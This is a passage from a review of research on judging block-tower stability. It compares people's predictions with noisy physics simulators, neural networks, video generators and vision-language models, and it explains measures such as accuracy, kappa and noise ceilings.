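| IPE model | 40.7% | 99.0% | 70.3% |
| LeNet | 91.3% | 89.0% | 90.1% |
| AlexNet | 91.5% | 92.3% | 91.9% |
| AlexNet, first trained on photographs | 94.5% | 94.7% | 94.6% |

People expected 62% of the stable towers to fall, and the IPE model expected 59% of them to. The networks' mistakes were split almost evenly between stable and unstable towers. People's overall accuracy was only about 15 points above the roughly 50% that someone would score by answering "fall" every time. The best network was far more accurate than the IPE model but far worse at matching people's judgments.

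The IPE model's result depends on how much noise it receives. As before, σ sets the size of the position errors, here in metres for cubes 1 m wide. φ sets the outside force, which in this version pushes the bottom cube during the first second, in a direction that changes 50 times a second. The paper gives φ without a unit, so its values can only be compared with each other. Each cell shows the percentage of towers the simulator judged correctly.

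| Push (φ) | σ = 0 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.15 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.2 | 91.3 | 83.2 | 72.2 | 58.5 |
| 35 | 87.2 | 83.4 | 75.7 | 66.8 | 53.8 |
| 40 | 79.5 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 59.4 | 52.1 |
| 45 | 71.3 | 69.1 | 62.6 | 54.2 | 51.0 |
| 50 | 63.8 | 61.8 | 56.4 | 51.2 | 50.9 |

Either kind of noise lowers the simulator's accuracy, and the two together lower it further. With the most noise, the simulator scores 50.9%, barely better than answering "fall" every time. Noise also raises the correlation with people's answers, from about 0.45 to 0.60 or more. The correlation can rise while accuracy drops because it uses the number of blocks that move, which still differs between towers when the simulator predicts that nearly every tower will fall.

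Choosing the settings by correlation alone would therefore have favoured a simulator that predicts collapse much more often than people do. Zhang and colleagues chose σ = 0.1 and φ = 40, which came close to people in both accuracy and correlation. The similar overall scores of 65.5% and 70.3% are partly a result of that choice. The researchers didn't directly fit the difference in accuracy between standing and falling towers, but it largely follows from the noise. Random errors topple standing towers more often than they steady falling ones, so noise reduces accuracy mostly on towers that stand.

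### The visual-instability scale

The third experiment tested whether people's mistakes were concentrated on towers that look precarious. Zhang and colleagues rated each tower's visual instability from 0 to 5. A tower is rated 1 if, for at least one cube, the combined centre of mass of the cubes above is 10 cm to the side of that cube's centre. Each further point adds 10 cm, and at 5 the centre of mass is directly above the cube's edge.

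The researchers made 100 standing towers at each level from 1 to 4 and restricted the camera positions so that the offsets were easy to see. LeNet still judged 93% of the towers at level 4 correctly, and the networks' accuracy barely changed from level to level. People and the IPE model consistently expected the towers at level 4 to fall. Both did better at lower levels, but were always much less accurate than the networks. AlexNet was also right about more than 93% of towers in the opposite case, where the tower looks stable but falls. The researchers give no human results for those towers, which would have helped test their argument that people don't systematically mistake falling towers for stable ones.

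The scale measures nearly the same thing as the margin of balance. For a sideways shift, a tower at level 4 is 0.1 m from its tipping point and one at level 1 is 0.4 m away. The match isn't exact because the scale ignores direction. A 0.4 m shift towards a corner moves the centre only 0.28 m towards each of the two nearest edges, leaving 0.22 m to spare. The scale is also essentially the maximum configural deviation, the measure that best predicted people's answers in the studies by Conwell and colleagues. So the experiment shows that people become pessimistic as the margin shrinks, but not whether they respond to the margin itself or to some visible feature that changes with it.

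A rough calculation shows how much of the IPE model's bias toward predicting falls could come from misjudged block positions. The figures are illustrative, not published results, and apply to a single joint below three cubes, with errors in one direction and no pushes.

| Visual instability | Margin | Joint fails, σ = 0.1 | Joint fails, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 m | under 0.1% | 4% |
| 2 | 0.3 m | 0.5% | 10% |
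| 3 | 0.2 m | 4% | 19% |
| 4 | 0.1 m | 19% | 33% |

With the σ of 0.1 that the researchers chose, a tower at level 4 would fall in about a fifth of runs, or about half if all three of its joints were equally precarious. That isn't enough for a consistent prediction of collapse, so the pushes must cause many of the predicted falls. They act on the base of the tower, much as a shaking table would. People who took the question to mean "Would this survive a small bump?" would make the same mistakes as the model without misjudging any positions.

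### Fewer pictures and other heights

A network trained on 200,000 towers may be too accurate to make human mistakes, since that is far more practice than anyone in the experiment had. In the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues reduced the training set to between 100 and 20,000 pictures. They trained each network on five separate samples of each size and averaged the results. The networks needed about 1,000 pictures to do as well as people.

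| Network trained on 1,000 pictures | Standing towers correct | Falling towers correct |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 68.0% | 69.3% |
| AlexNet | 71.8% | 70.1% |
| AlexNet, first trained on photographs | 72.5% | 74.2% |

These networks made about as many mistakes as people, but still divided them evenly. Their accuracy varied little with visual instability. A lack of training therefore has a different effect from the noise in the IPE model. Even so, LeNet's answers matched people's more closely after training on 1,000 pictures than on 200,000. One likely reason is that a nearly perfect network is confident about almost every tower, while a weaker one, like a group of people, is more confident about some towers than others.

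In the fourth experiment, the researchers tested the judges on 200 three-cube towers and 200 five-cube towers. The networks had trained only on four-cube towers. For the IPE model, the researchers increased the strength of the push in proportion to the number of cubes.

| Judge | 3 cubes | 4 cubes | 5 cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 200,000 pictures | 50.5% | 88.5% | 64.0% |
| AlexNet, 200,000 pictures | 52.5% | 89.5% | 65.5% |
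| AlexNet, first trained on photographs, 200,000 pictures | 51.0% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| AlexNet, first trained on photographs, 1,000 pictures | 55.0% | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| IPE model | 72.0% | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| People | 76.5% | 68.5% | 59.0% |

People and the IPE model were most accurate on three cubes and least accurate on five. The networks trained on 200,000 pictures did no better than chance on three cubes, which is strong evidence that they had not learned the centre-of-mass rule, since that rule is the same for every height. But on five cubes the best network was almost 20 points more accurate than people, and its average over the three heights was also higher (74.8% compared with 68.0%), so the table doesn't show a general failure to transfer.

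The sharp drop in accuracy on three-cube towers also isn't typical of neural networks. PhysNet and the network that Conwell and Alvarez trained both lost far less accuracy on unfamiliar heights. Training on four-cube towers may have led Zhang and colleagues' networks to rely on where each cube appears in the picture, but the experiment doesn't test this.

### Simulation or noise

Zhang and colleagues conclude that people have a mental model of the world, which these networks lack. They also argue that such a model is prone to certain errors simply because it works by simulation, as uncertainty about the scene carries through to the prediction. Their noise table counts against this second claim. Without noise, the simulator was right about 94.2% of the towers, almost the same as the best network. Even if all its mistakes had been about standing towers, it would have judged about 88% of those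 towers correctly, compared with 38% for people. An exact simulator therefore doesn't share people's tendency to predict that standing towers will fall. That tendency comes from the noise, which was added to the simulator but not to the networks.

A reviewer of Huang and Liu's article similarly argued that any model without noise has a perfect description of the scene, which people never have, and that this alone can make its answers differ from people's.

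Noise can also produce the asymmetry without any simulated motion. The earlier staircase calculations used only the centre-of-mass rule and random position errors, and they favoured collapse too. An accurate network would behave in much the same way. The three-cube staircase with shifts of 0.3 stands, but falls in 56% of noisy runs. Suppose someone showed a network many copies of it, each with the cubes displaced at random. If the network were right about 95% of the copies, whether they stood or fell, it would answer "fall" for

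0.95 × 0.56 + 0.05 × 0.44 ≈ 0.55

or 55% of them. The network would then expect a standing tower to fall, as people often do.

However, the way the noise is added matters. A network trained on blurred pictures labelled with what each tower really did would keep its penalty low by learning how often similar-looking towers fall. Half the towers in the set fall, so its predicted probabilities would average about 50%. Blur would make the network less accurate without biasing it toward predicting a fall, whereas people answered "fall" about 77% of the time.

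The IPE model handles uncertainty by displacing the cubes from its best estimate of the tower, which makes the simulated towers more crooked on average than the real ones. With σ = 0.1, the typical offset between neighbouring cubes grows from 0.29 m to 0.32 m, and the model doesn't correct for this. A network trained on clear pictures, with labels from this noisy simulator, would learn the same bias toward predicting a fall. It would have been a fairer comparison for the IPE model in the first and third experiments.

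It's unclear why people don't learn to correct for their uncertainty, since most stacks they see in daily life are standing. Participants in the main MIT experiment didn't improve even though they saw the outcome after each answer. People may prefer to say "fall" when in doubt because an unexpected collapse usually does more harm than a false alarm. This would resemble the bias toward caution that Liu and colleagues found with tilted objects.

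Signal detection theory measures how well people can tell two things apart separately from how readily they give one of the answers. A standard calculation from the theory assumes that people's impressions of standing and falling towers follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. On that assumption, if people became less ready to answer "fall", until both kinds of mistake were equally common, they would judge about 72% of each kind of tower correctly. That is almost exactly the score of the pretrained AlexNet after 1,000 pictures, so the overall difference between people and that network could lie in their readiness to answer "fall". The same adjustment would bring the IPE model's score to about 85%, so the model tells standing towers from falling ones better than people do, despite its similar overall score.

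The results for other heights need a different explanation. The simulator can judge three cubes without training because programmers gave it laws of motion that apply to any number of objects. A program that used only the centre-of-mass formula could too. The networks lacked a general rule, which need not involve simulation. The formula is just as accurate for tall towers, but noise would produce the gradual decline in accuracy from three cubes to five, since each extra cube adds a joint that can be misjudged.

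Zhang and colleagues accept that networks trained on more varied scenes might behave more like people, and that a simulator in the brain must be made of networks of some kind.

### Later networks that resemble people more

In 2025, Calabro, Bainbridge and colleagues found much closer agreement between people and a network in *Humans and convolutional neural networks prioritize similar visual features*. They trained Inception v4 from scratch on about 5,000 ShapeStacks towers, labelled with the true outcomes, and compared the network with 500 people who judged 550 new five-block towers. Each participant saw 80 pictures, had four seconds for each, and earned five cents for every correct answer.

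The network's predictions correlated at 0.718 with people's judgments, while the true outcomes correlated with those judgments at only 0.406. The network's correlation with the true outcomes was 0.509. If people and the network had nothing in common except that both were often right, their correlation would be the product of the other two:

0.406 × 0.509 ≈ 0.21

The real figure is more than three times as high. So the network and people gave high or low stability ratings to many of the same towers, even though the network used no simulation or added noise. Its accuracy was modest, averaging about 75% on its own test towers, which fits the earlier finding that LeNet resembled people more when it had less training.

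The researchers also recorded where 40 people looked while judging 100 of the towers. They compared these gaze maps with maps of the parts of each picture that most affected the network's answer when covered. The two kinds of map correlated at about 0.52, more than when the researchers matched maps from different pictures. People who gave the same answer about a tower looked at more similar places than people who disagreed.

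Calabro and colleagues argue that people may rely on learned visual patterns rather than physical calculation. But their "physics engine" was an exact simulation that gave only each tower's true outcome, "stand" or "fall". That puts it at a disadvantage against a network that gives graded probabilities, and the IPE model has always done better with noise than without. The researchers leave a comparison with the IPE model to future work. The correlation also can't show whether the network's predictions were, like people's, generally pessimistic.

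Another way to give a model human uncertainty is to train it on people's answers. *Testing the Limits of Fine-Tuning for Improving Visual Cognition* describes a vision-language model trained on one person's answer for each tower of two to four blocks. Only 63.5% of these answers were correct, but the model still became much better at predicting whether towers would actually fall, including taller ones. It was slightly less accurate than a version trained on the true outcomes. Random mistakes in the answers would largely cancel out over many towers, but the model could still learn a shared tendency to expect collapse.

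In that data, however, people may have had little tendency to expect collapse. Their answers had a correlation of 0.27 with the truth. If half the towers stood, that correlation and the 63.5% accuracy are compatible only if people answered "fall" for roughly 40% to 60% of the towers. People as pessimistic as those in the 2016 study would have produced a correlation of about 0.32 at the same accuracy. The strong expectation of collapse may therefore depend on which towers people see and how they are asked, and a model that reproduces it for one set of towers could be too pessimistic for another.

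## Scoring learned simulators against human predictions

A learned simulator is a network trained on examples to predict how a scene will move, without a hand-written physics engine. Researchers can score its predictions against what really happens or against what people expect to happen. One score can rise while the other falls. When Zhang and colleagues added noise to a simulator, its predictions became less accurate but closer to people's.

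### Accuracy, correlation, kappa and the noise ceiling

Accuracy is the share of towers that a model judges correctly, regardless of which towers they are. Two models with 75% accuracy may therefore make mistakes on entirely different towers.

The usual measure of human-likeness is the correlation between a model's predictions and the mean human response, such as the share of people who expect each tower to fall. This puts a model that answers only yes or no at a disadvantage. Suppose 90%, 60%, 40% and 10% of people expect four towers to fall. A model that predicts that only the first two will fall agrees with the majority every time, but its correlation is only 0.86. Smith and colleagues point out that a noisy simulator avoids this problem because its predictions are graded.

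Cohen's kappa (κ) compares yes-or-no answers. It measures how far two judges agree beyond what one would expect by chance, given how often each of them says "fall":

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose a model and the majority of people each answer "fall" for 80 of 100 towers, and their answers match for 80 of the 100.

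| | Majority: "fall" | Majority: "stand" |
|---|---|---|
| Model: "fall" | 70 | 10 |
| Model: "stand" | 10 | 10 |

If their answers were unrelated, both would be "fall" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the towers and "stand" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Chance agreement is therefore 68%, and kappa is

(0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

which is much less impressive than 80% agreement sounds.

Kappa excludes agreement that comes from a shared tendency to expect collapse, because it treats that agreement as chance. In some experiments, that tendency is one of the most distinctive features of people's answers. Kappa also doesn't distinguish shared mistakes from shared correct answers. Suppose half the towers in a set fall, and two judges each classify 80% of the falling towers and 80% of the standing ones correctly. Even if their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 68% of the towers. Chance agreement is 50%,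 so kappa is 0.36, almost the same as in the first example. To find out whether a model makes the same mistakes as people, researchers have to compare the observed agreement with the agreement expected from the two accuracies alone.

People also disagree with one another, which limits how well any model can predict their answers. Researchers estimate this limit, the noise ceiling, by splitting the participants at random into two halves and correlating the average answers of the halves. The result depends on the number of participants, since larger groups have steadier averages. It is also a little too low to be a true limit, because each half contains only half the data. If the halves correlate at r, a model that knew exactly how people in general would answer should correlate with the whole group's average at about

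√(2r / (1 + r))

which is 0.98 when r is 0.94, and 0.73 when r is 0.37.

### Stacks in Physion

Bear, Wang and colleagues (2021) used all these measures to compare networks with people on Physion, a collection of simulated videos with 150 test videos for each of eight kinds of scene. In the "support" scenes, stacks of objects may fall over, depending on their shapes and arrangement. The other scenes include dominoes, collisions, rolling objects and draped cloth.

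For every scene, the researchers asked whether a red object would touch a yellow one. Participants saw the first frame for two seconds, then a second and a half of the video, and answered yes or no. The correct answer was yes for half of the videos. In most scenes a moving object sets off the events, so viewers see some motion before they answer. In the support scenes, contact is treated as a sign that the stack has collapsed. A stack can also fall without the red object touching the yellow one, so the question differs slightly from "Will it fall?"

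The researchers recruited 800 people, 100 for each kind of scene, and excluded 112 who did badly on attention checks. Each person judged all 150 videos of one kind, after ten practice videos with feedback.

Three of the networks, GNS, GNS-R and DPI, received the exact positions of all the objects. They represent each object as a group of particles and learn how the particles affect one another. The other networks worked from the video. CSWM and OP3 learn to divide a scene into objects without position labels, while RPIN learns from labelled object positions. SVG predicts whole frames. DeiT and VGG are image networks pretrained on photographs, and the researchers added a part that predicts how their outputs will change over time.

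The table gives accuracy on the support scenes and, for comparison, on collisions between moving objects.

| Judge | Information received | Support | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | video | 76.3% | 80.9% |
| GNS | exact positions | 69.5% | 85.0% |
| GNS-R | exact positions | 68.6% | 84.2% |
| DPI | exact positions | 62.6% | 85.0% |
| CSWM | video | 69.1% | 55.2% |
| DeiT (LSTM version) | video | 68.7% | 68.1% |
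| VGG (LSTM version) | video | 67.5% | 65.1% |
| RPIN | video | 62.0% | 64.5% |
| SVG | video | 59.6% | 59.7% |
| OP3 | video | 51.6% | 51.1% |

Bear and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle for machines is working out the physical state of a scene from pictures. Across all eight kinds of scene, the networks given exact positions came closest to people. The collision results show this clearly, but the support results don't, because GNS did no better on stacks than CSWM, which was given only the video. People beat every network on stacks.

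One reason may be that small errors build up as a learned simulator predicts further ahead. These errors could be especially harmful in a stack, where a slight shift low down can bring down everything above it. Bear and colleagues report that objects in GNS's predictions tended to deform over time. GNS-R corrects for this by keeping objects rigid, but it did no better on stacks than GNS, so deformation can't be the whole problem. DPI also did poorly on stacks unless its training included them, whereas training on almost any kind of scene prepared it for collisions. DPI's score for stacks is uncertain, with an interval from 47.7% to 71.1%.

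Across all the scenes, more accurate networks also agreed better with people, by both correlation and kappa. Some of this is unavoidable, because people are usually right and a network that makes fewer mistakes will generally agree with them more often. None of the networks fully reached the researchers' "human zone", the range of scores that people get when compared with one another.

The videos that fooled people are a stricter test. On roughly 10% of the videos, fewer than a third of participants answered correctly. In many of these, objects were on the verge of falling, or another object hid something important. The answers of the networks given exact positions did not correlate with people's answers on these videos. Bear and colleagues suggest that people's answers were correct for most similar scenes, and that adding noise to the networks might reproduce people's mistakes. The IPE model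 also uses noise to explain why people expect a delicately balanced tower to fall.

The networks that worked from video didn't seem to benefit from simulating. Bear and colleagues trained a simple classifier to answer the contact question from a network's description of the visible part of the video, either alone or with the network's prediction of what came next. Adding the prediction made no overall difference, so these networks must have relied on cues in the visible part.

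### Noise in written and learned simulators

In *Probabilistic simulation supports generalizable intuitive physics* (2024), Wang, Jedoui and colleagues added noise to a physics engine instead of a learned simulator. They adapted seven kinds of Physion scene, including support, and showed people only 0.45 seconds of each video. They excluded 33 of the 350 participants, and the rest were right 81% of the time. Responses from the two halves of the sample correlated at 0.94.

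The researchers' version of the IPE model has six adjustable values, which set the uncertainty about the objects' positions, rotation and mass, and about the strength and direction of collisions. They ran it 20 times for each video and compared the share of runs that ended in contact with the share of people who expected contact. They fitted the values to a fifth of the videos. On the rest, the model was right 83% of the time, and its predictions correlated with people's at 0.87, more strongly than the true outcomes did.

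They then fitted the values to six kinds of scene and tested the model on the seventh. The correlation was again 0.87 on average and did not drop markedly for any kind of scene, including stacks. So noise settings that describe people's uncertainty about rolling balls and dominoes also work for stacks. This is good evidence against the worry that the IPE model fits tower judgments only because researchers tune it to towers.

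The same settings also helped predict where people thought the objects would touch. In units of the spread in people's answers, the model's answers were 1.07 from people's average, the true point of contact was 1.39 from it, and two halves of the participants differed by 0.50.

Every learned network in the study was less accurate than people and matched their judgments less closely than the noisy engine did. The networks also did worse on kinds of scenes missing from their training. However, the engine received the true three-dimensional layout with noise added, while the networks worked from pictures. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this difference and plan to test engines that get their information from a vision system.

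Some learned simulators are also probabilistic. SVG draws random values when it predicts frames, and so does MCVD, one of the video networks in Wang and colleagues' study. But in both studies the researchers fed the networks' internal values to a classifier instead of generating many possible futures for each stack and counting how many ended in contact, as the IPE model does. Their results therefore don't show how well a probabilistic learned simulator would match people if used that way.

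### Reconstructing the tower first

In 2017, Wu, Lu and colleagues combined learned vision with a physics engine in *Learning to See Physics via Visual De-animation*. Their network estimates each block's three-dimensional position and rotation from the silhouettes of the blocks in a picture. The physics engine then checks whether the reconstructed tower is stable, and a graphics program redraws it for comparison with the original picture.

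The researchers first trained the network on 10,000 simulated pictures with known block positions, then on another 100,000 labelled only as stable or unstable. In the second stage, they rewarded it both for redrawing the picture accurately and for judging stability correctly. This raised its accuracy on Lerer and colleagues' photographs of wooden towers only from 73% to 75%, so most of its ability came from the first stage.

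| Judge | 2 blocks | 3 blocks | 4 blocks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 67% | 62% | 62% | 64% |
| PhysNet | 66% | 66% | 73% | 68% |
| Visual de-animation | 76% | 76% | 74% | 75% |

Wu and colleagues compared their system with people on towers only by accuracy, which gives little indication of how closely its judgments match theirs. If one judge classifies 75% of the towers correctly and another 64%, they could agree on anywhere from 39% to 89% of them. The system's physics engine also had no noise, so there is no particular reason to expect its predictions to reflect people's uncertainty about delicately balanced towers.

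### Properties that a picture doesn't show

In Hamrick's towers of stone and plastic blocks, people could see which blocks were heavy. In the videos of *Physion++* (Tung, Ding and colleagues, 2023), viewers have to infer mass, friction, elasticity or deformability from how objects move. For instance, a collision may first show how heavy an object is. A curtain then hides the scene while the objects move to new positions, and the viewer predicts what will happen next. None of the nine kinds of scene is a stack, so the results bear on towers only indirectly.

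The 200 participants were right about 60% of the time. DPI, which again received exact information about the objects, did about as well, and the video networks did slightly worse. No network matched people's pattern of answers. The highest correlation between a network's answers and people's was 0.12, compared with 0.37 between two halves of the participants.

The 0.37 is low partly because each video had few viewers. Fifty people each saw 32 of the 192 videos for a given property, which gives about eight answers per video, or four in each half. The earlier formula implies that a perfect model of people in general could still reach about 0.73, so noisy data doesn't fully explain the networks' poor match.

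Tung and colleagues also report that the networks did worse than people on easy videos and better than people on hard ones, and they take this as a sign that networks predict differently from people. But they chose the easy and hard videos by how well people had done. Random guessing would be right about half the time in both groups, so it would also score below people on the easy videos and above them on the hard ones. The low correlation is better evidence that networks and people predict differently.

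Researchers still use these videos. *PhysMind* (2026) used 384 of the rigid-object trials to test its method, which turns a video into a runnable simulation.

### Networks that match people's accuracy on stacks

By 2026, a video network could beat people on Physion's stacks. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, compared three large networks with people, using only the human answers that Bear and colleagues had already published. They left the networks unchanged and trained a smaller network on top of each to predict contact, repeating the training eight times from different random starting values.

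The best of the three was V-JEPA2, which had learned from video by predicting missing parts in its own internal representation. It was right on 80.3% of the support videos, compared with 75.5% for people in this analysis. Across all the scenes, it scored 73.2% and people scored 74.2%. But the majority answer of its eight versions differed from people's majority answer on 26.4% of the videos. When the researchers split the people into two halves, the majority answers of the halves differed on only 4.8%. Kappa was 0.48 between the network and people, and 0.91 between the two halves.

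The 0.91 measures agreement between groups, and individuals may agree much less. Suppose 70% of people answer "yes" for half the videos and 30% do for the other half. Two people chosen at random agree 58% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.16. But two groups of 50 will almost always have the same majority answer, so the kappa between groups is close to 1. Bear and colleagues compared each model with single people, which lowers their kappas, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

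Li, Zheng and colleagues argue that the network reaches its answers differently from people, but the two probably made many of the same mistakes. The network agreed with the majority of people on 73.6% of the videos. If each had been right about 75% of the videos and their mistakes were unrelated, they would have agreed on about 62%, or 65% if the majority had been right about 80%. These figures cover all eight kinds of scene and could be different for stacks.

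The researchers also looked for features of the scenes that predicted where the networks and people would disagree. Features of the later events, such as the length of a chain of collisions, predicted this better than anything visible in the clip. The researchers suggest that the networks rely on regularities in the clip instead of simulating what comes next. That fits the networks' weakness on dominoes, where V-JEPA2 was 10.5 points less accurate than people. But a correlation with later events can't show how either people or networks reached their answers.

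### Video generators and falling stacks

A video generator can continue a scene from a single picture, so it should be able to show whether a tower falls. In many tests of these models, people rate the finished clips. *PhyGround* (2026) had at least two people assess each of 2,000 clips from eight models. In *CRONOS* (2026), which includes falling objects, all but one of the rated models averaged below 2 for event quality on a scale from 1 to 5. These ratings show whether a clip looks right to people, but not whether people would have predicted the same outcome from the first frame.

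Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Test*, tested 11 video models on pairs of almost identical pictures with opposite outcomes. A model solves a pair only if it gets both pictures right. Random guessing would solve 25% of pairs, and a model that always showed a collapse would solve none. Two of the 25 tasks are about whether a stack collapses. One uses simulated stacks of three blocks, and the other shows a stack of books after someone pulls away its prop.

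The block stacks form either a staircase or a zigzag, in which the top block shifts back the other way. The staircase falls when each shift is more than a third of a block's width, as the centre-of-mass rule predicts, and the zigzag falls when the shift is more than half a width. In the pairs, every stack is at least 0.2 widths from its limit. The closest pair of staircases would have shifts of about 0.13 and 0.53, and in the second, the centre of each upper block is already past the edge of the block below. Someone could solve every pair by comparing only neighbouring blocks, so these stacks don't test whether a model can combine the weight of several blocks.

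Even so, no model solved more than 5.3% of the pairs across all the simulated tasks. The best model, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 31.3% of the realistic pairs, for an average of 18.3% across the two sets. The models did badly mainly because they usually showed the same outcome for both pictures, as they did for 89% of the simulated pairs with a clear result.

Luo and colleagues also tested stacks much closer to their limit, varying the shift in 30 steps across the tipping point in four scenes for each of four tasks. The three video models they tested were almost as likely to show the event, such as a collapse, on one side of the tipping point as on the other. Vision-language models given the same frames did respond to the tipping point, so the pictures contained the information needed. An AI agent that wrote code to measure the pictures was right about every block stack in this test but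 solved only 60% of the pairs with propped books, where depth is hard to measure from a single view.

The models could often draw the right outcome when the instructions stated it. Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 solved 73.7% of all the pairs with the outcome stated and 18.3% without it, so its main difficulty was predicting the outcome from the picture.

Luo and colleagues collected no human predictions. People only labelled the outcomes of 600 generated clips, to check the two AI models that judged the results, and one of those models agreed with people on 79% of them. Without human predictions, it's hard to tell how far the video models fall short of human performance, because scoring by pairs heavily penalises a tendency to expect collapse. If we randomly paired standing towers with falling ones from the first experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people would get both right in only about 35% of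 pairs (0.38 × 0.93), because they expected most of the standing towers to fall. The Flip Test's block stacks are less finely balanced than many of those towers, so people would probably do better on them.

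## Vision-language models given the tower task

A vision-language model has already learned from very large collections of pictures and text, so it can attempt the tower task without special training. A researcher can upload a photograph of a tower and ask whether it will fall. The result depends on the model's grasp of physics, but also on whether it can find the blocks, understand the question and reply in a form that the researcher can score. New models appear every few months, so the date of each score matters.

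### Early models and wooden towers

*Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, published in January 2025, covers five models from 2023 and early 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4V and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus were among the largest of their time, while Fuyu, Otter and LLaMA-Adapter V2 were much smaller. The researchers showed each model 100 of Lerer and colleagues' photographs of wooden towers. All the models named the background colour almost perfectly, but most of the small ones had trouble listing the colours of the blocks from top to bottom.

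When asked whether the tower was stable, only GPT-4V did significantly better than chance, and not by much. Its odds ratio was 2.6, meaning that the odds of it answering "stable" were 2.6 times as high for a tower that stands as for one that falls. If a model is equally accurate on both kinds of tower, that ratio corresponds to about 62% correct answers. Claude 3's ratio of 2.0 would correspond to about 59%, which could be chance. The 107 people who judged the same photographs were right 65.6% of the time, only slightly more often than the better models.

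GPT-4V was also the only model whose answers were related to people's. In a statistical model that predicted individual people's answers, GPT-4V's answers explained 6.6% of the variation and the average human answer explained 35.4%, which correspond to correlations of roughly 0.26 and 0.60. The human figure is higher partly because an average over 107 participants is much less noisy than one model's yes or no. If each person correlates at 0.60 with the average, two individuals should correlate with each other at only about 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36. GPT-4V therefore resembled a typical person somewhat less than another person would, but the gap is smaller than the one between the published figures.

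The researchers also used the pictures from Zhou and colleagues' Jenga study, in which people imagined removing one marked block from a pile. The models had difficulty counting the blocks, and even the best, Claude 3, was off by more than one on average. GPT-4V and Fuyu were nearly as accurate as people at estimating how many blocks would fall. But when asked to rate from 0 to 100 how responsible the marked block was for the pile's stability, Fuyu and Claude 3 answered 100 for every picture, and Otter and LLaMA-Adapter V2 always answered 50.

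These scores may underestimate what the models could do. The researchers limited Claude 3's responses to between three and six tokens (short pieces of text), which left no room to reason step by step. They also found that changing a few characters in the prompt could change a model's answers in a task about an astronaut's choices.

### Stacks of two to six objects

In August 2025, Han and colleagues published a larger test, with 888 scenes from ShapeStacks. Each model received images of a stack from several viewpoints and had to predict whether it would collapse. The nine open models, whose weights anyone can download, classified 51% to 58% of the stacks correctly. Of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o scored 56.0%, o4-mini 59.3% and o3, which generates a long chain of reasoning before answering, 64.1%. Human experts scored 77.9%.

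A score of 64.1% on this collection is only slightly above what a simple shortcut would achieve. Calling a stack unstable only if something rests on a curved surface, as described earlier, would score about 62% on the full test set. The best image network that Groth and colleagues trained in 2018 could do only this task, but it reached 84.9%.

Han and colleagues read the models' written reasoning to see where it went wrong. The models usually checked the objects one by one and declared a stack stable if they found no fault. They made three kinds of mistake:

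- **Seeing.** They rarely got the number or colour of the objects wrong, but often misjudged how far one layer stuck out over another.
- **Physics.** They sometimes treated a cylinder lying on its side as if it were upright.
- **Logic.** They sometimes concluded that a stack was stable because it wasn't moving, although the prompt said that the picture showed a single moment.

The researchers consider the first kind the most serious, because reasoning from a wrong offset is likely to produce a wrong answer. This fits the success of Luo and colleagues' AI agent, which measured the pictures with code. More elaborate reasoning didn't help by itself. In the InternVL3 family of models, steps such as checking a result or abandoning a failed approach were about equally common in right and wrong answers.

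### A height bias in models

Han and colleagues also looked for the human tendency to distrust tall or crooked stacks. They measured each model's leaning with the score

tanh((r − s) / s)

where r is the share of standing stacks that the model judges correctly and s is the share of falling ones. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The score is 0 if the model is equally accurate on both kinds, positive if it leans towards "stable" and negative if it leans towards "collapse". A model that always predicted a collapse would score −0.76, the lowest possible value. The people in Zhang and colleagues' first experiment, who were right about 38.0% of standing towers and 92.9% of falling ones, would score −0.53.

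By this measure, the models differed widely. Gemma3-12B predicted that nearly every stack would collapse, while InternVL3-38B called nearly every stack stable, yet their accuracies were similar, at 50.7% and 54.7%. All nine open models leaned more towards "collapse" when the blocks were badly aligned, and most did so as stacks got taller. Han and colleagues call these biases human-like, which fairly describes how the answers change from one stack to another. But many of the models lean towards "stable" overall, whereas people usually lean towards "collapse".

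Taller stacks in the collection also differ in other ways, so the researchers made the set described earlier, in which a stack gets taller but keeps the same margin of balance.

| Model | 2 cubes | 4 cubes | 6 cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B | 0.99 | 0.62 | −0.35 |
| Gemma3-27B | −0.15 | −0.52 | −0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.72 |

Gemma3-27B's accuracy on standing stacks was about 85% of its accuracy on falling ones when the stacks had two cubes, but only about 6% when they had six. All the InternVL3 and Gemma models shifted towards "collapse" with each increase in height, but the three Qwen models followed no steady pattern. Han and colleagues suggest that models pick up the bias from real-world pictures, in which tall piles are less stable. They don't report human answers for these stacks, which would be valuable because none of the experiments on people described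 earlier varied height while keeping the margin of balance constant.

### Training models on towers

One remedy for general models that judge towers poorly is fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on examples of one task. In *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2-VL, an open model from Alibaba. They generated single-column towers of two to seven blocks and asked the models "Will the tower fall?", telling them to answer yes or no. They scored each answer by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the two words.

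Before training, the models did no better than chance. After training on 10,000 pictures of towers with two to four blocks, they judged about 68% to 83% of new towers of those sizes correctly. People did worse, correctly judging 62%, 71% and 68% of towers with two, three and four blocks. With five, six and seven blocks, people were right about 65%, 58% and 56% of towers. Oddly, people did worse with two blocks than with three, but there were only 20 pictures of each size, so a few misleading towers could explain the difference.

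The trained models did worse on taller towers, but still better than before training. Models trained on towers of five to seven blocks did no better on those sizes than models trained only on smaller towers. Han and colleagues found the same with another Qwen model. It judged 68.3% of taller stacks correctly after training on stacks of two or three objects, and 67.8% after training on the taller stacks. They suspect that tall stacks are too hard for a model to learn much from. Li, Leonardis and Fritz, by contrast, concluded in 2016 that a network learns richer features from complicated towers.

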